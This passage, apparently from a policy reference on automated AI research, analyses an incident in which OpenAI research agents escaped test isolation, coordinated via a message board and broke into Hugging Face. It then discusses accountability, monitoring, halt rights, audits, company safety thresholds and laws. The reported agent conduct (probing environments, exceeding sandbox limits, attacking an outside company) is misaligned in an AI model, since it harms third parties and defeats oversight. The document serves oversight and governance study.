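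OpenAI's own report covers a longer period but contains little about people. It does not identify the team that noticed the board in May, explain why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue, or name who approved the restart. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report includes essentially no reasoning from employees. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

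Outsiders can therefore read why an agent joined the attack but not why a person let the evaluation continue, which matters more for assigning responsibility. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs, so some of the human reasons may later become public.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised a new protocol for incidents in which models misbehave. The protocol will set out which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, the system now pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

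OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' reasoning too. It says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors with the incident in mind. Staff had already seen signs of trouble 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in, so a lack of alerts was not the main problem.

The 30-minute rule seems more important, because it changes what happens by default. On 27 June the alert was real, and the responders understood much of what it meant. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the evaluation if the alert counted as severe. Whether it would have counted is hard to know, because OpenAI was still working on its severity levels when it published the report.

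### Was divided responsibility the cause?

Weak security is the simplest explanation of the incident. If the isolation had held, the agents could not have attacked anyone, and there is evidence that OpenAI had neglected security. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives months earlier. A Chinese summary of the story, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI says it takes all such reports seriously.

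Poor alignment also explains a lot. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using tools in unintended ways, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A model that stops when its task is impossible would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Some agents read the board and refused to take part in the attack, so other responses were possible.

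Neither explanation accounts for the six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in. By 5 July, staff knew that the isolation had failed badly, and evaluations resumed two days later. Divided responsibility fits this period well, because different groups had seen different signs and the leaders lacked an important piece of information.

The delay may also have made the model worse. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board, and agents with this training set up the new board in July. If the team had been able to stop the training in May, the model might never have learned the habit. This resembles the pipeline from A to E, where a fault at one step becomes part of the model that does the next step.

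However, the on-call responders of 27 June had much of the relevant information and still saw no need to stop. If executives were putting release dates first, as The New York Times reports, a single person with all the facts might have made the same choice. That would be a bad decision by identifiable people, which is different from the problem of many hands. Employees also said, in 杨's summary, that OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer made many of the everyday security decisions, so identifiable people did have authority over security.

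Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) take this view further in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They describe the incident as a series of management decisions over 64 days and argue that words such as "rogue" help the company avoid blame, much as Nissenbaum described people using computers as scapegoats. They are right that the agents cannot carry the blame, but the agents' behaviour still helps explain the incident. If OpenAI fixed only its safeguards, it could deploy a model with the same tendencies elsewhere.

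On balance, weak security and poor alignment made the attack possible, and divided responsibility is a likely reason nobody stopped it in time. Pressure to meet release dates may have mattered just as much. The two are hard to separate because OpenAI has not published the staff's own reasons.

### A named owner for each contribution

The most obvious remedy is to give each contribution one named owner who answers for it. Others can still work on it and share responsibility, but the owner has to know its state, receive every warning about it and decide what to do.

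Making one person responsible for reporting problems helps because people who see a problem together often leave it to each other. Suppose five people notice a warning and each has a 40% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If each assumes somebody else will do it and the individual chance falls to 5%, the chance of any report falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single person who knows that reporting is her job could easily do better than that.

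The company has to name the person responsible before the work starts. If it picks someone after a failure, it is only choosing whom to blame. Thompson (2017) returned to the problem of many hands in complex organisations in *Designing Responsibility*, whose title suggests that an organisation can design responsibility in advance.

### An owner for the joins

Assigning an owner to each contribution would not be enough, since many of the failures in the earlier sections came from combinations of contributions. At OpenAI, the message board first appeared in training, reappeared in an evaluation, and used a service shared by many kinds of work. The training, the evaluation and the service could each have had a conscientious owner without anyone being responsible for the board.

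It isn't practical to name an owner for every join. A chain of 12 contributions has 11 handovers, but any two contributions might interact, and there are

12 × 11 / 2 = 66

pairs. A better arrangement is to make one person responsible for the combined model. This person would receive the warnings from all the steps, compare the model with a fixed baseline, and confirm who checks what at each handover. With such an owner, the sightings in May and on 27 June would have reached the same desk before the restart.

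The points where a developer's work meets an outside company's need an owner too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that models from Meta and Anthropic also broke into real companies during tests. Both developers traced these cases to an error by the same contractor, Irregular, which had let the models reach the internet. Irregular says it has fixed the problem. An owner at each developer could have checked before the test that the models were offline. This was also a common-cause failure, since one contractor's mistake affected two competitors.

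### A standing right to halt work

An owner who can't stop the work has little control over it. A company could give everyone who works on a model the right to pause a run, and require approval from someone outside the team to restart it. Restarts need particular care because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that began after evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The obvious cost is false alarms. If a pause costs *C* and an incident would cost *H*, it is worth pausing whenever the probability of an incident is above

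C / H

If a pause costs $200,000 and an incident costs $50 million, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident is above 0.4%. A responder who is 98% sure that an alert is harmless should therefore still stop the run. Responders will probably stop runs too rarely, because their own team bears the cost of a pause at once, while much of the harm from an incident may fall on another company, as it did here. A halt can also achieve less than it seems to if the computing power moves to other models.

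A right to halt a run does little good if people are afraid to use it. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two had worked on the investigation of the incident, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of repeatedly breaking its rules on handling information, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The article also reports Korbak's account, which is that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But the three wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If so, that fear would discourage people from stopping a run, whatever the true reason for the dismissals.

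OpenAI's board can also delay a model's release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony that the board's Safety and Security Committee has twice formally requested that a model be delayed and met no pushback. The campaign still doubts that the committee is independent enough, partly because of the events around the incident. In any case, a board committee is much too slow to respond to an alert at night.

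### Internal audit

Someone also has to check whether these arrangements work. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies have internal auditors, as is standard in large firms. These auditors are employees, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. The teams that do the work manage its risks, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge those teams, and the auditors examine whether both groups do this properly.

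At an AI company, auditors could take 20 recent alerts and trace who received each one, what that person decided and whether the right people heard about it. They could also send a test alert at three in the morning and time the response. If auditors had done this at OpenAI in June, they might well have found that reports of misbehaving agents did not reach the leaders who needed them. The auditors could not have stopped the agents, because audits happen only every few weeks or months.

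Schuett also suggests that the auditors serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives could then have gone to people who report to the board, instead of relying on the executives who wanted the tests to continue.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior management may gain influence over it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. The last limit is serious in AI research, where few people know what good practice looks like. Internal auditors also answer to the company's own board, so they cannot replace external auditors.

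### Owners who do not understand the work

The best objection to this is that a named owner who doesn't really understand the work is only someone to blame. Suppose a company makes an engineer the owner of model A's 10,000 practice problems. Agents wrote and filtered them, her manager wants them by Friday, and she approves them after reading 30. If model E turns out badly, the record will contain her name and the time of her approval. She will be a moral crumple zone, and the company may feel no need to ask who set the deadline.

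Mosier's results do not resolve this objection, because her participants could check the automation against other instruments. The engineer has little to check the problems against and no time to do it, so feeling accountable would mostly make her anxious.

The person named as owner of a piece of work needs enough time to understand it, access to the records and the power to reject it. Comprehension audits could test whether she has understood it. If she lacks the time, access or power, she should be able to decline the role without harm to her career, and the work should wait until someone can take it on.

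That would limit how much the agents can usefully produce. If an owner needs five hours to understand a contribution, she can answer for about eight in a 40-hour week. If her team's agents produce 30 a week, the company needs more owners or slower agents. If the company instead orders her to sign for all 30, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever gave the order, by Thompson's two criteria.

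## Do company rules and laws cover the whole pipeline?

An owner can refuse to sign for a contribution she doesn't understand, but she can't decide how much of the company's research to automate. Companies set limits on automation in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out the safeguards required for different AI capabilities or risks. Governments can also set these limits by law.

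Whether a rule covers the whole pipeline depends largely on what triggers it. Suppose that models A, B, C and D build model E with hardly any human work. A rule triggered by a single model's abilities may never apply, because none of the four could do the whole job alone. A rule triggered by release applies to E only when customers get it, and by then E may have spent months writing training data for its successor. To cover the pipeline from the start, a rule has to be triggered by how far the company has automated its research, or by a close substitute such as the speed of that research.

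### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research that the company meets if its models can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of 5, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automated research.

Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities overall. It compares the rate with what it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly cause much of the doubling, so that even greater acceleration seems likely.

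Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, the factor for one year is 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18.

The second way of meeting the threshold concerns the pace of research as a whole, so it would cover the pipeline from A to E however the company divided the work, but it covers only speed. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. It decided this because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, which is a different problem from the loss of oversight. If the supply of chips stopped growing and agents made up for it by doing nearly all the research, progress would continue at its old pace while people understood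 less and less of the work. The threshold would remain unmet until the models could replace the whole research staff.

### What followed when Anthropic met it

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found this statement in the documents for the company's stock market listing and found no separate announcement. In an earlier version of the documents, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in its test report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had placed that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

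Acting on a forecast makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. In the same documents, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast. According to Zinner, the filing omits which future models Anthropic has in mind and the size and timing of the acceleration it expects, and Anthropic had also kept its forecasts out of METR's published assessment.

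Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment and a better internal search for jailbreaks. It also aims for what it calls "eyes on everything", in which it logs all critical AI development and has AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with the published principles for Claude. This would come close to an audit trail for the whole pipeline, but AI would do most of the reading, so problems the AI reviewers miss could go unnoticed.

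These plans are fairly soft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, but Anthropic writes that such goals "are not hard commitments". It does report its progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed its goal for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. That goal, however, concerned safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and has little to do with how Anthropic builds its models.

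Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It now promises to delay development mainly in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own measures are not yet as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, though Anthropic could still choose to pause.

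The November decision also revealed a gap between a company-wide threshold and duties that depend on particular models. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. But Anthropic crossed the threshold because of its overall pace, and has not identified a current model that did. If no model counts as highly capable, the duty to get a review may not apply, even though automation has gone further than ever. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications", and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

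Models that never leave the company are at least partly covered. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports include internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and always include any model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". That seems to mean level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, so a model that leads most of the research at level 4, with people approving the results, would not automatically be included. None of the work Anthropic measured in August was at level 5.

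### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer ...", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI would recognise this by either of two signs:

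- "a superhuman research-scientist agent"
- an improvement as large as the one from its model o1 to its model o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, for several months

At High, OpenAI requires only stronger security controls, but models that reach High for cyberattacks also need safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. This promise is much firmer than Anthropic's, but it takes effect much later, at five times the old pace instead of twice.

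OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator. In its example, an improvement takes four weeks, a fifth of the roughly 20 weeks it would have taken in 2024. If the company waits three months to be sure that the faster pace will last, it will make about three such improvements before it stops, which is more than a year of progress at the 2024 rate.

The High level is also difficult to apply because OpenAI's automated "research intern" sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer but can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on an online forum, objects that OpenAI decides such questions itself. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 test report without an outside evaluator. The essay also points out that OpenAI has never defined what would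 meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI's wording also refers throughout to "the model", as if a single model caused the acceleration. In the pipeline from A to E, each model might contribute a little to the acceleration, and OpenAI could truthfully report that none had reached Critical. To avoid this, the company would have to treat the models and the software connecting them as one system.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar pair of thresholds. A model reaches the lower one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with earlier years. It reaches the higher one when it can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind responds by strengthening the model's protection against theft and extending its safety reviews to large-scale use inside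 the company.

| Threshold | What it depends on | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement of all research staff | What its models can do | Goals for security, logging and testing |
| Anthropic, doubled progress | The pace of research as a whole | The same goals |
| OpenAI, High | A model's effect on researchers' work | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | What a model can do, or how much faster it makes progress | A halt until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards |
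| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A model's effect on the pace of progress | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | What a model can do | Stronger security and a safety review |

Several of these thresholds depend on the speed of research, which reflects the process more directly than a test of one model would. None depends on how much of the work AI leads or on whether people still understand that work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish automation figures, but neither has proposed a level at which it would limit anything.

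### Can a red line be both concrete and relevant?

One reason may be that nobody knows where the limits should be. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and current and former staff of frontier AI companies. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

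The central difficulty, according to a forecasting researcher, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could pass the benchmark without being able to speed up research much, or speed up research without passing it. A red line at "autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to the concern, but people could keep disagreeing about whether it had been crossed.

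Other objections were more practical. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another participant thought a red line could hold back useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. A former company researcher called a red line the dumbest possible supervisor but also the most trustworthy, since everyone can see how it works.

Field and colleagues report that almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on automation, but only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random. The interviews took place before most of the changes described in this reference, so some participants may have changed their minds.

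Anthropic's experience since then supports the forecasting researcher. Its threshold is closely related to the danger, and the company has had to revise the definition twice in 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that doubling meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added the exception for steady progress, admitting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Zinner reports that METR, even with access to private data, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, while most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

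The dilemma is less serious if crossing the threshold has modest consequences. A crude measure may be good enough to trigger an audit even if it is a poor reason to ban a technology. A tax authority can investigate unusual accounts without first proving fraud. Likewise, a regulator could examine any company where AI leads more than, say, 40% of the research, even though the danger isn't thought to jump at exactly that point. A company might try to stay just below the threshold, for example by grading some tasks lower, so an auditor would have to check the grades too.

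### When OpenAI restricted one model

A rule about one model can restrict that model while others make up for most of the lost computing, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have Critical abilities in cyberattacks. The company announced that it could not rule them out, and it allowed the model to run only in higher-security research environments. Within a week, Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their chips for experiments, and other models made up for about 85% of the loss.

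The published figures also reveal how large Astra's part was. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. If Astra-class models had *A* chips before the restriction and the others had *B*, then

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra therefore had about a quarter of the chips in these experiments, and the restriction moved about an eighth of all the chips to other models.

The restriction suited OpenAI's purpose, which was to contain a model that might be dangerous. OpenAI could do this without reducing its research. But a government that used the same rule to slow research would achieve very little, because researchers would carry on with one or more slightly weaker models. The company could still report full compliance, and work on the other models might even help to build Astra's successor.

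After the July incident, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning then fell sharply. Limits on shared infrastructure are harder to avoid by switching models, because the other models need that infrastructure too.

The comparison is limited because the August figures cover a single week and only reinforcement learning. They also follow a period of disruption, so teams may have had a backlog of other experiments. OpenAI interprets the pattern as substitution, and its researchers also described finding other uses for the chips. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that a new rule frees up.

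### Four sets of laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large developers of frontier models. A developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, and it must report any critical safety incident within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers but does not require an outside audit.

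New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely follows California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

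Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code must assess risks throughout a model's life, and the capabilities they should consider include the ability to automate AI research. They must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

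| Rules | In force from | Models used only inside the company | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Covered by the framework and by summaries to the state | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Covered much as in California | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Probably covered much as in California | Required every year from 2028 |
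| EU code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Covered if the model is on its way to the market, otherwise unclear | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

The EU's rules have the most obvious gap, because the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market. A company that plans to sell model E must consider its risks during development. A research model that the company never intends to sell may fall outside the rules, especially if the company uses it only internally. The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was a research model of this kind.

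The American laws cover internal use better, but they largely let companies decide what to report. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current reporting rules either cover the use of AI in internal research poorly or don't specify which indicators to report. A developer in California could describe careful tests of each model without reporting the share of research that AI leads or the number of steps that nobody checks.

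Incident reports have a similar weakness. They work for sudden events, such as a break-in, but not for a slow loss of understanding or twenty approved changes that each make a model slightly worse, because neither produces an incident on any particular day.

Companies' risk categories can also leave out the research process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's safety practices to the Californian and European rules. Its contents list risk tiers for cyber offence, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not for automated research. OpenAI tracks self-improvement separately in its *Preparedness Framework*. Automated research could still come up under loss of control, but a regulator would have to look for it there.

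### How much an outside auditor would see

Whether Illinois's audits can fill these gaps depends on what the auditors are allowed to examine. An auditor who only checks that a company follows its own framework will find nothing wrong if the framework doesn't cover the pipeline. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, therefore defines four levels of assurance.

| Level | Assurance | What it involves |
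|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited | A few weeks on one AI system, with access to several versions of the model and a little non-public information |
| 2 | Moderate | At least several months on one or more systems and the company's practices, with internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring |
| 3 | High | Deeper and more continuous access than at level 2 |
| 4 | Very high | Continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors |

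An automated pipeline probably needs at least level 2. At level 1, auditors could study model E in detail without learning who or what chose its training data. At level 2, they would also get samples of training logs and records of how the company divides its computing power, and could ask staff how they approve changes in practice. Levels 3 and 4 would give more protection against a company that shows auditors one process and uses another, but their methods are much less mature.

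METR's recent work gives an idea of how far practice is from these levels. Its assessment of Anthropic lasted about eleven weeks and included interviews and internal data, much like a level 2 audit. But it mostly covered the pace of research, and Anthropic withdrew the part on how it divides its computing power, though level 2 auditors should see those records. The investigation at OpenAI after the July incident was narrow and took only six days.

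Both companies have promised to go further by giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research that AI leads.

Embedded evaluators could follow one dataset through every step or sit in on the decision to launch a training run, which visitors can rarely do. The promises are voluntary, though, and a company could withdraw access when an evaluator finds something embarrassing. The evaluators' usefulness will depend heavily on who pays them, whether they can publish without permission, and whether they can go to a regulator if the company refuses to show them something. In METR's review of the August risk report,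 Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether important findings depended on it. Embedded evaluators need at least a similar right.

### Reporting how far automation has gone

A more direct way to cover the pipeline is to make companies report on it. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that policymakers consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports could cover the share of research that AI systems produce, how quickly algorithms are improving, where companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions, how they oversee it, and any incidents with internal systems.

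Their main reason is that automation might make progress accelerate very quickly, and only the companies have the data to predict this. Whether progress accelerates depends heavily on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which measures whether the growing workforce of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress slows down if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

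Central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are very uncertain. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Better estimates would require data on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Few parliaments could pass a law in the time such an acceleration would leave, which is a good argument for collecting the data now.

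The cost of reporting seems modest, since Anthropic and OpenAI already collect much of the information. Comparability is a bigger problem because the two companies measure different things. A regulator would have to impose common definitions, which would soon become outdated. Companies would also have a reason to interpret them in their own favour, particularly if a high figure led to more regulation. METR's doubts about Anthropic's staff survey show how much the wording of a single question can matter.

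The strongest objection to publishing the reports is that they might help competitors. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for that reason, and a government that required every company to publish such evidence would almost certainly speed up the whole industry. Publishing automation figures could also intensify competition, because a company that learns its rival has automated 60% of its research may feel it has to catch up.

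Confidential reports to a government would avoid much of this. Officials could compare companies and ask about unusual figures without revealing the details to competitors. But the reports would be an attractive target for spies, and few governments employ enough people who could interpret them. Outside researchers could not correct mistakes in the reports, and the public would have to trust officials who may want their country's companies to win. Writing about powers to slow research, Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company but a favoured one.

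A sensible compromise would be for companies to publish a few broad figures and report the details in confidence. OpenAI already supports part of this. It has written that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. For the confidential part, a government could place its own staff inside the companies, as the US does with inspectors at nuclear power plants. Inspectors can check the figures against what they see, but they may come to share the company's view of what is normal.

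Reports alone would not stop anything. A government would learn from them, for example, that a company had automated three quarters of its research, but it would still have to decide whether that was too much.

### Caps on research computing

Some proposals would limit the process directly. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down, with checkpoints where developers would have to show that their models are safe enough to continue. He followed up in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Bodkin and colleagues, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in August 2026 to cap the computing power for research that makes AI more capable and to require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

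A cap on research computing applies no matter how a company divides the work among its models. OpenAI could not have avoided such a cap by moving chips from Astra to other models, because the chips would still count towards the same total.

How much a cap would slow research depends on what it covers. Take Cotra's assumption that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power for experiments. If a cap halves only the computing power for experiments, then

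√(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

so research slows by about 29%. A company could make up for this by running twice as many agents. If the cap also halves the computing power for agents, and agents do practically all the work, the rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

or half of what it was. The effect would still fade over time. As soon as agents need only half the computing power for the same work, the rate is back to 0.71, so the government would have to keep tightening the cap.

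Enforcement would be difficult too. The same chips can serve customers, train models and run safety experiments, and a company would have an incentive to label its research as something else. Improving a model's ability to find its own mistakes could count as safety research, capabilities research, or both. If inspectors classified such work too strictly, the cap would hold back safety research.

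A cap could do a lot of harm, since slower research also delays useful products and medical advances. A cap in one country would help developers elsewhere, and it would make it easier for a company already ahead to stay ahead. An international agreement would avoid part of the problem, but each country would want to verify that the others were complying. Caps are therefore much harder to justify than reports, unless the reports show that progress is accelerating dangerously.

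### A delay before a new model does research

A mandatory delay would give companies time to test a new model while any bad trait is still confined to it. In the pipeline from A to E, E could not write training data for its successor until the delay ended, and the company would use A in the meantime.

A delay also limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. Suppose a company needs *d* months to build each new model, and may use it for research only after a delay of *L* months. The number of rounds per year in which the newest model helps to build the next is

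12 / (d + L)

| Time to build the next model | Rounds per year without a delay | Rounds per year with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 3 |

The delay has little effect while development is slow and a much larger one when development speeds up. However fast the research becomes, a delay of *L* months allows at most 12/*L* rounds a year, or four if the delay is three months. This is attractive in a rule meant to prevent a runaway process, because the rule works without anyone having to measure the rate of progress.

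It's less clear what would count as a new model. Companies update their models all the time, and if every small update restarted the waiting period, researchers would always have to work with outdated models, including when fixing safety problems. But if small updates didn't count, a company could turn A into E through a long series of them without ever having to wait. AI research would also be hard to separate from ordinary programming, since an agent that fixes a bug in the company's data-processing software may also be improving the next model's training data.

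A company that obeys the delay would use weaker agents than a rival that doesn't, and outsiders would have trouble noticing a violation because the agents are used internally. Signed records that identify the model behind each run would help outsiders detect violations, as would evaluators embedded in the company. The delay wouldn't improve safety if the company simply waited, so a regulator would have to specify what the company must test during those months and what happens if the model fails.
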